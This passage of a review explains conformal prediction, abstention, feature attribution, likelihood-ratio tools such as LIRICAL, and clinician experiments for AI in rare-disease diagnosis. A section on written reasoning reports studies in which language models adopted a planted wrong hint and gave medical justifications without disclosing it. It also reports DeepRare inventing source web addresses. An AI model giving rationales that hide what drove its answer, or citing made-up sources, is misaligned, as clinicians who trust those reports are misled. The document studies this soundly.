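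Agreement between ten models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between ten independent experts. When all ten models miss the same patient at screening, a clinician who relies on their agreement will be falsely reassured. Wide disagreement is probably a more useful signal, because when each model predicts a different disease, most of them must be wrong.

### How conformal prediction works

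Conformal prediction gives a list of possible diagnoses instead of a single diagnosis with a percentage. The developer chooses a coverage rate, such as 90%, and the method makes the lists long enough to include the true diagnosis for at least that share of patients.

Suppose a model assesses heart scans from patients with thickened heart muscle. To get 90% coverage, a developer could take these steps:

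1. Set aside 19 patients with known diagnoses and keep them out of the model's training. These are the calibration patients.
2. Run the model on each of them and record the probability it gives to the correct diagnosis.
3. Sort the 19 probabilities from highest to lowest and find the 18th. Suppose it is 15%.
4. For every new patient, list all diagnoses with a probability of at least 15%.

| Diagnosis | First patient | Second patient |
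|---|---|---|
| Heart disease from high blood pressure | 62% | 40% |
| Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (inherited thickening) | 25% | 30% |
| Amyloidosis (protein deposits) | 9% | 18% |
| Fabry disease | 4% | 12% |
| Diagnoses on the list | 2 | 3 |

The longer list for the second patient reflects the model's greater uncertainty.

The 18th probability gives 90% coverage if the new patient comes from the same population as the 19 calibration patients. The probability that the model gives to the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to fall in any of 20 places in the ranking. The diagnosis is on the list if that probability falls in one of the first 18 places, which happens 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor model will produce longer lists.

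The coverage guarantee requires new patients to resemble the calibration patients. Mehrtens and colleagues tested this on microscope images of tissue that might contain tumours. Coverage fell below the target on images from hospitals that had not supplied the training data, and when the researchers changed the proportions of healthy tissue and tumour. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored coverage, but few hospitals could collect that many images of a rare disease.

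### Coverage overall and within one condition

The 90% in this example is an average over all patients, and coverage for a single condition can be much lower. Suppose 900 of 1,000 skin images show common moles and 100 show melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If the lists include the correct diagnosis for 94% of the moles and 54% of the melanomas, overall coverage is 90%.

Mehrtens and colleagues found this pattern when they trained and tested five neural networks to recognise seven skin conditions. They calibrated each network on 500 images and averaged the results over ten random choices of those images. The guarantee held overall, but the lists included the correct answer more often than promised for common moles and less often for every other condition, including melanoma. Clinicians would want the opposite, because missing a melanoma is far more dangerous than missing a mole.

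The obvious remedy is to calibrate each condition separately, setting its threshold from the sorted probabilities of patients with that condition alone. This guarantees coverage within each condition, but it requires a minimum number of patients. With nine calibration patients, a new patient's probability is equally likely to fall in any of ten places among the recorded ones. To cover nine of the ten, or 90%, the developer has to use the lowest recorded probability as the threshold. With eight patients there are only nine places, and covering eight of them gives 88.9%. The developer can then guarantee 90% only by putting the condition on every patient's list.

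| Coverage promised within a condition | Fewest calibration patients |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

A developer would need the records of about nine million people to find nine patients with a condition that affects one person in a million. As with recalibration, their records have to stay out of the training data.

Even with nine patients, the guarantee holds only on average across all the groups of nine that the developer might have drawn. If all nine have obvious disease, the threshold will be too strict for milder cases. In about one in 20 groups, the true coverage for the condition would be below 72%.

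For the woman with Fabry disease, the diagnosis in question is sepsis. A developer could calibrate a sepsis model on nine other patients with Fabry disease, but the coverage would again be an average, this time over Fabry patients with and without sepsis. To promise 90% coverage for those who have sepsis, the developer would need nine Fabry patients with sepsis. If 5% of Fabry patients in hospital develop it, the developer would need to find about 180 Fabry patients in hospital.

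A list of possible answers is also less useful when there are only two. It can contain "sepsis", "no sepsis" or both, and her doctor learns nothing from a list that contains both.

### Methods for long-tailed data

Calibrating each condition separately becomes impractical when there are hundreds of rare ones. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) show this in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, using photographs of 1,081 plant species, many with only a handful of images. They aimed for 90% coverage.

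| Method | Average length of list | Species covered less than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all species | 1.6 | 421 |
| Adjusted for how common each species is | 2.6 | 180 |
| Separate threshold for each species | 780 | 0 |

A single threshold gives short lists, but they regularly leave out more than a third of the species. Using separate thresholds makes the lists unusable. Researchers have tried several compromises, each of which gives up part of the guarantee.

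Clustering groups classes for which the model's scores behave similarly and sets one threshold for each group. Ten conditions with three calibration patients each would then share 30. But the developer needs enough patients with a condition to judge which group it belongs to. Ding and colleagues found that when a class is too rare to place in a group, the method in effect gives it the ordinary threshold for all classes, so the rarest conditions gain nothing from clustering.

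The adjustment in the table's middle row divides each diagnosis's probability by how common that diagnosis was in the training data. The first heart patient has a 62% probability of heart disease from high blood pressure and a 4% probability of Fabry disease. If these conditions made up 60% and 1% of the training data, the ratios are about 1 and 4. The scan has made Fabry disease four times as likely, so it goes on the list ahead of the common diagnosis. This is equivalent to correcting the base rates as if every condition were equally common. The 90% guarantee over all patients remains, but there is still no guarantee for any particular condition.

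A developer can also give extra weight to chosen classes. When Ding and colleagues did this for endangered and other at-risk plants, coverage of those species improved, the lists grew slightly, and coverage of other species did not noticeably fall. A hospital could do the same for rare diseases that have an effective treatment.

Another compromise takes a weighted average of the single threshold and the separate ones. With 99% of the weight on the separate thresholds, the average list of plants shrank from 780 species to 7.6. The guaranteed overall coverage falls from 90% to 80%, but actual coverage in the tests stayed close to 90%.

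*Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (Liu, Huang and Ong, 2025) describes a method that makes it harder for common classes to get onto a list when the model ranks them low. To keep the promised overall coverage, the method relaxes the threshold, which lets in more of the rare classes. On a collection of everyday images with 1,000 classes, this cut the gap in coverage between common and rare classes from 2.2 to 1.1 percentage points. That gap is between two large groups, and coverage varied much more between individual classes. A refined version of the method reduced a measure of that variation only from 19.0% to 15.9%.

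The newest approach guarantees macro-coverage, which is the average of the coverage rates for all conditions. In *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026) weight the calibration cases so that a condition with five cases counts as much as one with 5,000. They aim slightly above the target to allow for the conditions with the fewest cases. In a test on 857 species of plants and animals with a target of 90%, the average list had 7.5 species, compared with 206 when each species had its own threshold.

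Macro-coverage is still an average. If a system covers nine conditions perfectly and never lists the tenth, its macro-coverage is 90%. The method also has to count every condition without calibration cases as a complete failure. If these make up more than 10% of all conditions, it can reach 90% only by listing every diagnosis for every patient. In a system covering all 6,527 disorders in Orphanet's catalogue, this would happen if 653 had no calibration cases. The developer can avoid it by giving these conditions no weight, but the guarantee then excludes them. The developer can also guarantee average coverage over families of related conditions, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues do for groups of related plant species, but a rare member of a family may then have very little effect on that average.

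All of these results come from plants, animals and everyday objects, and the 2026 tests left out species with too few images to measure. The same arithmetic applies to patients, but the length of the lists in medicine would depend on how well the model separates diseases.

The length of a list matters because someone has to work through it. Ding and colleagues simulated an expert who always recognises the correct answer on a list and a person who picks from it at random. The very long lists from separate thresholds worked well for the expert but were nearly useless to the guesser. A doctor who has never seen a disease may be closer to the guesser, unless a test can rule each candidate in or out.

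### What abstention costs

A system can also use its confidence to decide when to abstain. Some researchers do this with conformal prediction, accepting an answer only if the list contains a single diagnosis. Mehrtens and colleagues explain that this is a mistake, because a system choosing between two diagnoses with a target of 90% could list both for 90% of patients and give a single wrong diagnosis to the other 10%. The lists would include the correct diagnosis for 90% of patients, as guaranteed, but every answer the system accepted would be wrong. In practice, single-diagnosis lists tend to be more accurate than others, but the method does not control how much more accurate they are.

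One recommendation is to choose a confidence threshold directly, using calibration cases to find one above which the answers are accurate enough. Raising the threshold makes the remaining answers more accurate at first, but it also leaves fewer calibration cases above the threshold, which eventually lowers the accuracy that a developer can guarantee.

When a system abstains, some patients get no answer, and this may happen more often to those with rare conditions. Suppose a system abstains for 10% of 990 patients with common conditions and for seven of ten patients with rare ones. Its overall abstention rate, 106 of 1,000 patients, sounds acceptable even though most of the patients with rare conditions get no help. The other three may be worse off, since the system may have been confident only because their illness looked like a common one. If the developer reports accuracy on answered cases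 alone, the seven patients are left out of the results, and the other three hardly affect the figure even if all their answers are wrong. Reporting how often the system abstains for each condition, or for rare conditions as a group, would reveal the problem.

When an AI system abstains and hands a case to a person, this can help the patient if that person is a specialist in the right field, but it may not if the doctor has never seen the disease. In an external test of *RareLens*, 23 practising physicians and the AI system assessed 371 recorded cases of rare disease and 916 other cases. Without AI, the physicians recognised that a rare disease was likely in 36.9% of the rare cases, compared with 78.4% for the system. The physicians raised fewer false alarms, so overall accuracy was similar. But for a patient with a rare disease, a system that leaves the decision to a general doctor could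 make a missed diagnosis more likely.

When a system declines to answer, a bare "I don't know" gives the doctor little to work with, while a short list of candidates or a note about missing information could suggest the next test. ConfiDx is a language model trained to state when a diagnosis is uncertain and explain why. For a patient with thickened heart muscle, a useful explanation might be that the record contains no enzyme measurement to rule out Fabry disease. A model can point out that gap only if Fabry disease is among its candidate diagnoses. Otherwise, it may explain its uncertainty entirely in terms of common diseases, and the explanation would give the doctor no reason to order the enzyme test.

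## Tests of the explanations themselves

Researchers can partly test whether an explanation is faithful to the model by changing the inputs it names and checking whether the output changes. A faithful explanation may still not be useful for a patient with a rare condition. Most explanations compare the patient with something else, such as an average patient, a past case or a published description, and the comparison may be poor if comparable cases are missing.

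### How feature attributions work

For an image, feature attribution is usually a saliency map. In the basic version, software calculates how much slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would change the model's score for a diagnosis, then colours the pixels with the largest effect. A map can expose a bad shortcut, such as a model for detecting collapsed lungs that responds mainly to the chest drain. But it shows only where the model responds, not what it has learned about that area. If a model mistakes Fabry disease for heart disease from high blood pressure, the map may highlight the thickened heart muscle. That map would be faithful and look sensible, but it wouldn't reveal the error, because thickened muscle is a sign of both diseases.

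For a list of inputs such as laboratory values, the most common approach uses Shapley values, according to *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026). The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Suppose a sepsis model uses only heart rate and a kidney measurement, and gives these risks for one patient:

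| Patient's own values used | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| Heart rate only | 15% |
| Kidney measurement only | 10% |
| Both | 30% |

Heart rate adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 15 points. The kidney measurement adds 5 or 15 points, an average of 10. The two values add up to 25 points, the full difference between 5% and 30%. With 20 inputs there are more than two billion billion possible orders, so software usually approximates the values.

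Most models need a value for every input. To calculate the risk from heart rate alone, the software has to fill in a kidney measurement, and it usually takes values from a sample of other patients, called the background data. The 5% in the first row is the model's average prediction for those patients.

### A baseline of common patients

The background data determines what counts as normal. Suppose a model adds 0.1 percentage points of sepsis risk for each unit of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The woman with Fabry disease has a level of 150 and the hospital average is 90, so her creatinine gets an attribution of 6 points. If the background data came from people with Fabry disease and damaged kidneys, whose average was 145, the attribution would be 0.5 points. Her predicted risk is the same either way, and both figures describe the model correctly.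 But the first could suggest new kidney damage to her doctor, while the second shows that her level is ordinary for someone with her disease.

Hospitals will rarely have the second kind of background data. A random sample of 100 patients has only about a 5% chance of including anyone with a condition at the 1 in 2,000 threshold. The software also creates artificial patients by mixing her values with other people's, such as a patient with her creatinine but the age and urine results of a healthy 20-year-old. The model's predictions for these combinations affect her attributions, even though it may have learned nothing reliable about such patients.

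Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, studied how the choice of background data affects explanations in intensive care. They trained a neural network to predict death in hospital from 21 measurements, using records of 44,918 patients, 8.8% of whom died. When the background data have the same death rate, the baseline is close to the prediction for a typical survivor, which probably exaggerates the attributions for patients who died. The researchers compared this background with one in which half the patients had died.

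The researchers looked for attributions that went against the general trend, such as a patient's age affecting risk in the opposite direction from that of other patients of similar age, and marked 14. The balanced background removed 11, and balancing the group of patients whose predictions were being explained removed two more. The last belonged to a patient with an unusually high chloride level, which they concluded was probably a real outlier.

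This is useful evidence that the choice of background can create odd attributions. But the researchers identified the odd ones by eye, and a patient with a rare condition may go against the trend for a good medical reason. Balancing by outcome would not help the woman with Fabry disease much, because nearly all patients in both halves of the background would still have common conditions.

### Stability and faithfulness of attributions

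Two models can make almost the same predictions but have different explanations. Creatinine and urea, another waste product, usually rise together when the kidneys fail, so one model may rely mostly on creatinine and another mostly on urea, depending on chance events in training.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when inputs are correlated like this, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. One of its experiments trained 50 models on the same data with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. The order of importance was unstable for 23% of the pairs of inputs, and close to a coin toss for the worst pair. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in models built on data from the Framingham study of heart disease. The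 two blood pressure readings were the most important inputs in one model and ranked last in some others.

*φ-Table* (2025) found that importance rankings calculated from as few as 50 cases were stable. However, the experiment varied the number of cases used to explain a model, not the number used to train it. The result suggests that a hospital could summarise an existing model with a small sample, but not that a model trained on 50 patients would have stable explanations.

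Attributions are less certain when a model is trained on few patients. Suppose that with 2,500 training patients, the estimated effect of creatinine is 0.1 points per unit, with a standard error of 0.02. With 25 patients, the standard error would be about ten times as large, or 0.2. The attribution of 6 points for the woman with Fabry disease would then have a standard error of 12 points, and her doctor could not tell whether creatinine should raise or lower her risk. The usual bar chart would show the 6 points but not the standard error.

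In a perspective article, Alshreef gives a similar warning about rare breast cancers and suggests that simpler models with inputs chosen in advance may be preferable to complex ones explained afterwards. This advice doesn't come from an experiment, but it fits the calculation. A simple model trained on 25 patients is also uncertain, but its developers can report how uncertain each input's estimated effect is.

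Researchers can test an explanation's faithfulness by replacing the inputs that have the highest attributions with typical values and checking that the prediction changes more than when they replace other inputs. For a patient with a rare condition, this test has the same weakness as the attribution, because the typical values come from patients with more common conditions. Liu and colleagues instead trained new models on only the top-ranked inputs and found that the ranking from balanced data gave better discrimination. This shows that the inputs contained useful information, but not that the original model had used them.

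### Similar past cases

A system can explain its output by showing similar patients, as GestaltMatcher can with faces. It will always find a nearest patient, even if nobody on file has the same condition, so the distance to that patient may be more informative than the case itself.

A raw distance between the current patient and the most similar past patient means little to a clinician, but the system can compare it with the distance from each past patient to their own nearest neighbour. It can then report, for example, that only 2% of past patients were at least as far from their nearest neighbour as the current patient is. This gives the clinician a reason to distrust both the prediction and the similar case shown beside it.

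The result depends on how the system measures distance. Alshreef lists several measures for comparing sets of data, including the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how inputs vary together. Suppose creatinine and urea have a correlation of 0.9. A patient who is two standard deviations above average on both is about 2.1 from the average patient. A patient who is two standard deviations above average on creatinine but two below on urea is about 8.9 away, because that combination is much rarer. A measure that treated the inputs separately would put both patients at 2.8.

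Distance can reveal only differences that the system has recorded. If the inputs leave out Fabry disease and the woman's other values are ordinary, she will seem to have many close neighbours. A distance based on the full record, including her diagnosis, would be a better guide to whether a comparable case exists.

### LIRICAL: a calculation that explains itself

Some systems do not need a separate explanation, because a clinician can follow the calculation. Robinson, Ravanmehr and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Clinical Genomics with a Likelihood Ratio Paradigm*, built the matching tool LIRICAL on this principle. For each finding and each candidate disease, it calculates a likelihood ratio:

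likelihood ratio = share of patients with the disease who have the finding ÷ share of patients with other genetic diseases who have it

The first share comes from published data on patients. For example, 19 of 437 people with neurofibromatosis type 1, a genetic disorder that causes tumours on nerves, had seizures. LIRICAL calculates the second share by averaging the finding's frequency over all the other diseases in its database. This assumes that the patient has a genetic disease, which is reasonable in a genetics clinic but not at a first visit to a family doctor.

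LIRICAL then multiplies the starting odds of the disease by the ratios. Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 10,000, and the patient has three findings with ratios of 50, 20 and 30.

| Evidence | Odds of the disease |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 to 10,000 |
| First finding (ratio 50) | 1 to 200 |
| Second finding (ratio 20) | 1 to 10 |
| Third finding (ratio 30) | 3 to 1 |

Odds of 3 to 1 equal a probability of 75%. LIRICAL shows the ratios as bars, with findings that support the diagnosis on one side and those against it on the other. A clinician who thinks a finding, such as short sight in an adult, is a coincidence can remove it and rerun the calculation. The display is faithful because the bars show the ratios that LIRICAL multiplies.

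The probability LIRICAL gives a disease depends as much on the starting probability as on the patient's findings. By default, LIRICAL treats every disease in its database as equally likely at the start, so a disease with three known patients has the same starting probability as one with thousands. *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization* (Beckwith, Danis and colleagues, 2024) gives that probability as 1 in 8,297. If the disease affected one in a million of the people tested, the same three findings would give a probability of only about 3%.

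Beckwith and colleagues let clinicians raise the starting odds for a group of diseases they suspect. One setting multiplies the odds of each disease in the group by about six, which would raise the 75% in the example to about 95%. In tests on 787 published cases, this improved the average rank of the correct disease. But the researchers always chose a group related to the correct diagnosis, and they acknowledge that a wrong suspicion could push the correct disease down the list.

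Robinson and colleagues tested LIRICAL on 384 published cases of 262 diseases. With genetic data, it ranked the correct gene in the top three in 92.9% of cases, about the same as Exomiser. The average probability it assigned to the correct diagnosis was 67%, which fell to 3% when the researchers replaced the patients' findings with random ones. The findings therefore strongly affect the result, as the display implies. But the accuracy figures come from published cases, so they may be affected by the leakage that Jiang and colleagues later measured.

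### Frequencies from a handful of patients

The accuracy of LIRICAL's results depends on the frequencies it uses, which for many rare diseases come from a few published patients. If three of four patients had a finding, the best estimate of its frequency is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 99%. If this is the first finding in the example and 1.5% of patients with other genetic diseases also have it, the likelihood ratio is 50, with an interval of about 13 to 66.

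| True frequency in the disease | Likelihood ratio | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 13 | 44% |
| 75% | 50 | 75% |
| 99% | 66 | 80% |

If the frequencies for all three findings were each based on three of four patients and all erred in the same direction, the final probability could be anywhere from about 5% to 87%. A bar based on three of four patients looks the same as one based on 300 of 400.

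When no frequency is available, which is often, LIRICAL assumes that every patient with the disease has the finding. If the true figure is 30%, this makes the ratio more than three times too large. The Monarch Initiative's *Frequencies and HPO Annotations* describes another problem, in software that reads the same database. When the database gives a percentage without the number of patients, the software assumes five patients and rounds, so a finding that affects 5% of patients becomes zero out of five. Users can avoid this by raising the assumed number to 100. Where the database does record counts, a tool could show them to clinicians. For ReNU syndrome, the database lists low-set ears in 5 of 20 patients and developmental delay in 16 of 16, which is still consistent with a true frequency of 79%.

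A finding that nobody has yet reported in a disease can cause a larger error. According to its documentation, LIRICAL assigns a ratio of 1/100 to a finding unrelated to anything in the disease's description. If 20% of patients with a disease have a certain finding, there is a 41% chance that none of the first four published patients had it. If the fifth patient has it, LIRICAL could cut the odds in the example from 3:1 to 3:100, even though the finding should have counted in favour of the disease. The display shows a large bar against the diagnosis, so a clinician can catch the mistake, but only if the disease still ranks high enough for someone to look at it.

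LIRICAL also treats findings as independent. If the second finding in the example almost always accompanies the first, it adds almost no information, and its ratio should be close to 1. The correct odds would then be 3 to 20, a probability of 13% instead of 75%. One of LIRICAL's sample reports shows a combined ratio of about 890 million for a simulated patient, which is best read as a very strong match, not near certainty.

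*CAVaLRi* (2024) extends the method to patients with long lists of findings and learns from data how much weight to give the findings as a whole relative to the genetic evidence. This could reduce the overcounting, but the frequencies still have to come from published patients. Better descriptions help more directly. *Curation and expansion of the Human Phenotype Ontology for systemic autoinflammatory diseases* reports that LIRICAL matched patients to these diseases better after curators improved the entries.

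### DeepRare's references and its mistakes

A language model's rationale is easier to read than a row of likelihood ratios, but harder to check. Zhao and colleagues asked ten physicians who specialise in rare diseases to assess the references cited in DeepRare's rationales for 180 cases. Three physicians reviewed each case. Of the references, 95.4% counted as accurate, meaning that they were reliable and directly relevant to the system's final diagnosis.

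The paper's abstract describes this result as 95.4% agreement on DeepRare's "reasoning chains", but the physicians rated only the references. They did not assess whether each source supported the sentence that cited it, whether the conclusion followed, or whether DeepRare had ignored evidence against its diagnosis. The audit also did not test faithfulness, since a reference could be excellent and still have had no effect on the ranking.

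A good reference can also support a wrong diagnosis. DeepRare's first diagnosis was wrong in over 40% of cases on average in the main tests, so many of the references that passed probably concerned a disease the patient did not have. Physicians did reject some references for this reason, and others because DeepRare had invented the web address when it had no real source to link to. Invented addresses are most likely for diseases with little literature, so the average of 95.4% may be too high for the rarest ones.

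Zhao and colleagues also examined 200 cases in which the correct disease was missing from DeepRare's top five. Three specialists sorted the failures by cause.

| Cause of failure | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave findings the wrong weight | 82 | 41% |
| Chose a disease that looks similar | 77 | 38.5% |
| Chose a different disease with a related cause | 31 | 15.5% |
| Made a factual error | 5 | 2.5% |
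| Misused a source | 5 | 2.5% |

In one case, DeepRare gave too much weight to a positive antibody test, which occurs in many conditions, and too little to a very low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which is much more specific. It also often confused CTCF-related disorder with Cornelia de Lange syndrome, a similar-looking genetic condition that also affects development.

Only ten of the 200 failures involved a false statement or a misused source, so a clinician who checked every fact and link would have found nothing wrong in about 95% of them. It would be more useful to ask which finding best separates the first diagnosis from the next, and whether the patient has been tested for it. LIRICAL makes this easier by scoring each finding, while a rationale may mention a decisive finding and a trivial one in the same sentence.

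### Explanations written after the ranking

*Rare-Disease Diagnosis on the ZebraMap Multimodal Case Report Dataset* (Islam, Jamal and Alkhathlan, 2026) describes a system that completely separates diagnosis from explanation. The system uses text search and trained classifiers to rank 1,727 diseases for each patient. Once the ranking is final, a language model writes the explanation from the case, the top diagnosis, up to three alternatives and some supporting text.

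An advantage of this arrangement is that a persuasive explanation cannot change the diagnosis. But because the language model played no part in the ranking, its explanations can only give reasons for the result, not describe how the system reached it. The model will also generate reasons for a wrong diagnosis. The system's accuracy depended heavily on the number of cases of the disease in the training data.

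| Training cases of the disease | Test cases | Top-1 recall | Top-10 recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 624 | 3.9% | 21.2% |
| 5–9 | 417 | 17.3% | 46.3% |
| 10–49 | 2,337 | 35.9% | 61.2% |
| 50 or more | 7,517 | 32.2% | 56.5% |

For diseases with one to four training cases, the top diagnosis was wrong 96% of the time. A clinician who asked for an explanation each time would almost always get reasons for the wrong diagnosis.

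Islam and colleagues also gave the system similar past cases to use in both the ranking and the explanation. Top-10 recall fell from 55.1% to 50.9%, but the explanation scores rose, with factual grounding going from 3.9 to almost 5 out of 5. The researchers suggest that similar cases gave the language model more details to cite but also made competing diseases look more plausible.

The higher explanation scores are weak evidence that the explanations improved. Software calculated the factual grounding score from features such as the explanation's length and the number of sources attached, without any clinician reading the explanation. Adding past cases supplies more sources, which could raise the score without improving the explanation. When the researchers compared four language models on the same 256 cases, three received identical scores for grounding, citations and overlap with the clinical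 record. Three models are unlikely to have written equally good explanations on every measure, so the scores probably reflect little of what the models wrote.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Many language models write out reasoning before or alongside an answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether that reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. They gave 100 questions from American medical licensing exams to each of GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. For each question, they asked for up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

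In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six mostly smaller models, using 150 questions. They removed each clinical concept that a model had cited as important, and 23% of the removals changed the answer. In one question, a newborn had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini recognised DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited the facial features among its reasons. Removing the facial features did not change the answer, but removing the heart defect did.

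This kind of test cannot establish that models often justify an answer after the fact, though both teams take the results as signs of this and may be right. Suppose LIRICAL gives a disease odds of 3,000 to 1, and the clinician removes a finding with a likelihood ratio of 50. The odds are still 60 to 1, so the top diagnosis stays the same, and the test would count the finding as unused even though it contributed to the result. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower limit on how much the steps matter.

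The same problem could explain a surprising result from Bolla and colleagues. Removing a finding changed the model's answer less often when the original answer was right (21%) than when it was wrong (40%). The researchers suggest that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts. A simpler possibility is that several findings often support the correct answer, so removing one makes little difference. Some changes may also have been random, because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. A model whose answers often vary in this way would look more faithful in this test.

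Another experiment by Afolabi and colleagues is more convincing because they knew what had changed the answer. They gave each question a hint that named a wrong option as correct. GPT-5 chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while GPT-5 and Gemini almost never did. The software used to find mentions could miss subtle ones, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In most of these cases, a reader would have seen medical reasons for an answer that came from the hint.

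The records of patients with rare conditions often contain earlier misdiagnoses. If a referral letter confidently names the wrong disease, a model might adopt that diagnosis and then justify it from the patient's symptoms. The effect could be smaller than with a hint that states the correct answer, because a letter is less direct. A clinician can check for this by removing the earlier diagnosis from the notes and asking the model again.

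More direct tests are starting to appear. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) describes a method for models that interpret medical images. Researchers edit the model's reasoning, for example by changing "left" to "right" or "mild" to "severe", and check whether its answer changes to match. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal activity, although researchers have made such comparisons in general models.

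Exam questions include rare diseases, but they are tidy cases with a short list of possible answers. A test closer to practice would use patients whose rare condition is already in their notes. For the woman with Fabry disease, a language model might write that it had interpreted her creatinine in light of her diagnosis. Researchers could run the model several times on her full notes and several times on a copy with every mention of Fabry disease and its treatment deleted. If its estimate of her sepsis risk stayed the same, the statement would probably be false, since the diagnosis should change what her creatinine means. If the estimate changed, the diagnosis had some effect, though not necessarily the right one.

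## Experiments with clinicians

Explanations help patients only if they lead clinicians to accept the AI's answer more often when it is right or reject it more often when it is wrong. Researchers test this by showing clinicians short descriptions or images of patients, called vignettes, together with advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong. Some of the clinicians have to receive the advice without an explanation, so that the researchers can separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice.

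### Saliency maps for genetic syndromes

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with 31 medical geneticists. Each geneticist looked at photographs of 18 children, three with each of five genetic syndromes and three with none, and chose one of the six answers for each child. They then looked at the photographs again with the output of a neural network and could change their answers. All of them saw the network's probability for each answer, and 13 also saw a saliency map of the face and scores for the contribution of the eyes, nose and mouth. The researchers chose photographs so that the network was right about two children with each syndrome and wrong about the third.

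An answer scored +1 if it changed from wrong to right, −1 if it changed from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise. An average of +0.10 therefore means accuracy rose by 10 percentage points. The geneticists rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

| Average change after seeing the AI output | Prediction only (18 geneticists) | With explanations (13 geneticists) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | +0.056 | +0.031 |
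| Accuracy, AI right | +0.190 | +0.146 |
| Accuracy, AI wrong | −0.213 | −0.205 |
| Confidence, AI right | +0.296 | +0.409 |
| Confidence, AI wrong | −0.056 | −0.154 |

Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by about 21 percentage points, with or without explanations. Confidence fell only a tenth of a point further in the group with explanations, and with so few participants the difference may be due to chance. A further fall in confidence could be useful in a clinic, because a geneticist with doubts can order a genetic test.

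The experiment was also too small to show that explanations make no difference to accuracy. Judging by how much individual results varied, the true difference between the groups on wrong predictions could be as large as about 18 percentage points in either direction, so the explanations could have prevented most of the harm or nearly doubled it.

One photograph suggests why a saliency map might not help. The network gave a child with Kabuki syndrome an 89.5% probability of having 22q11.2 deletion syndrome. The map highlighted the eyebrows, which can look distinctive in Kabuki syndrome. Accuracy fell whether or not the geneticists saw the map, but it fell further among those who did. A specialist on the research team thought that many clinicians might not know about the eyebrows. Highlighting a real clue only helps clinicians who know what it means, and they often won't when the condition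 is rare.

The researchers chose these five relatively well-known syndromes partly because most practising geneticists would have met patients with them, and the network's dataset held between 247 and 591 photographs of each. Even so, accuracy fell with the AI's help on the nine harder photographs, which showed subtle features. It fell by 2 percentage points in the group without explanations and by 8 in the group with them. On the nine photographs with obvious features, accuracy rose by about 14 points in both groups.

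The overall gain depended on the network's error rate, which the researchers had set in advance. At the rates in the table, predictions without explanations would do more harm than good if the network were wrong about more than 47% of patients. The system that Islam and colleagues tested was wrong about 96% of patients whose disease had one to four training cases. Each wrong prediction might do less harm for such diseases, though, because clinicians may be more likely to miss the diagnosis even without it.

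### A list of diagnoses, then the reasoning

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) tests language models' lists of possible diagnoses separately from their written arguments for those diagnoses. The study included patients with nine rare blood diseases at West China Hospital in Chengdu.

In the first phase, seven language models read 158 admission records and listed the ten most likely diagnoses for each patient. The researchers had removed any stated diagnoses but kept descriptions of scans and biopsies. The records were not public, so the models had probably not seen them in training. The best model, o1-preview from September 2024, had a top-10 recall of 70.3%. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.577. This is the average score across cases, where a case scores 1 if the correct disease is listed first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on.

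All seven models did poorly on the same four diseases: AL amyloidosis, Castleman disease, Erdheim-Chester disease and POEMS syndrome. These diseases affect several organs, and the patients' records contained fewer of the terms that point to the diagnosis. There were also fewer publications about these diseases than about the others, except for acquired haemophilia. The models did especially well on acquired haemophilia, so they can apparently perform well on a disease with few publications if it is distinctive.

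The models also tended to do best on the patients whom the admitting physicians had assessed most accurately. The correlation between the models' and physicians' scores was 0.57 for top-10 recall and 0.65 for reciprocal rank. Physicians would therefore often get the best help with the easiest patients, although a model sometimes listed a disease that the physician had missed.

In the second phase, 28 physicians each diagnosed five of these patients. Seven were consultant haematologists, seven were attending haematologists, seven were attending physicians in other specialties and seven had recently finished residency. They diagnosed each patient first from the record alone, again after seeing a list of ten diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and finally after reading the model's analysis and step-by-step reasoning.

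The list significantly improved the physicians' scores overall. The recent residents and the physicians from other specialties improved, but the haematologists, whose scores had started much higher, did not improve significantly. After seeing the list, the four groups no longer differed significantly, but each had only seven physicians, so real differences could easily remain. Reading the reasoning did not significantly improve scores further.

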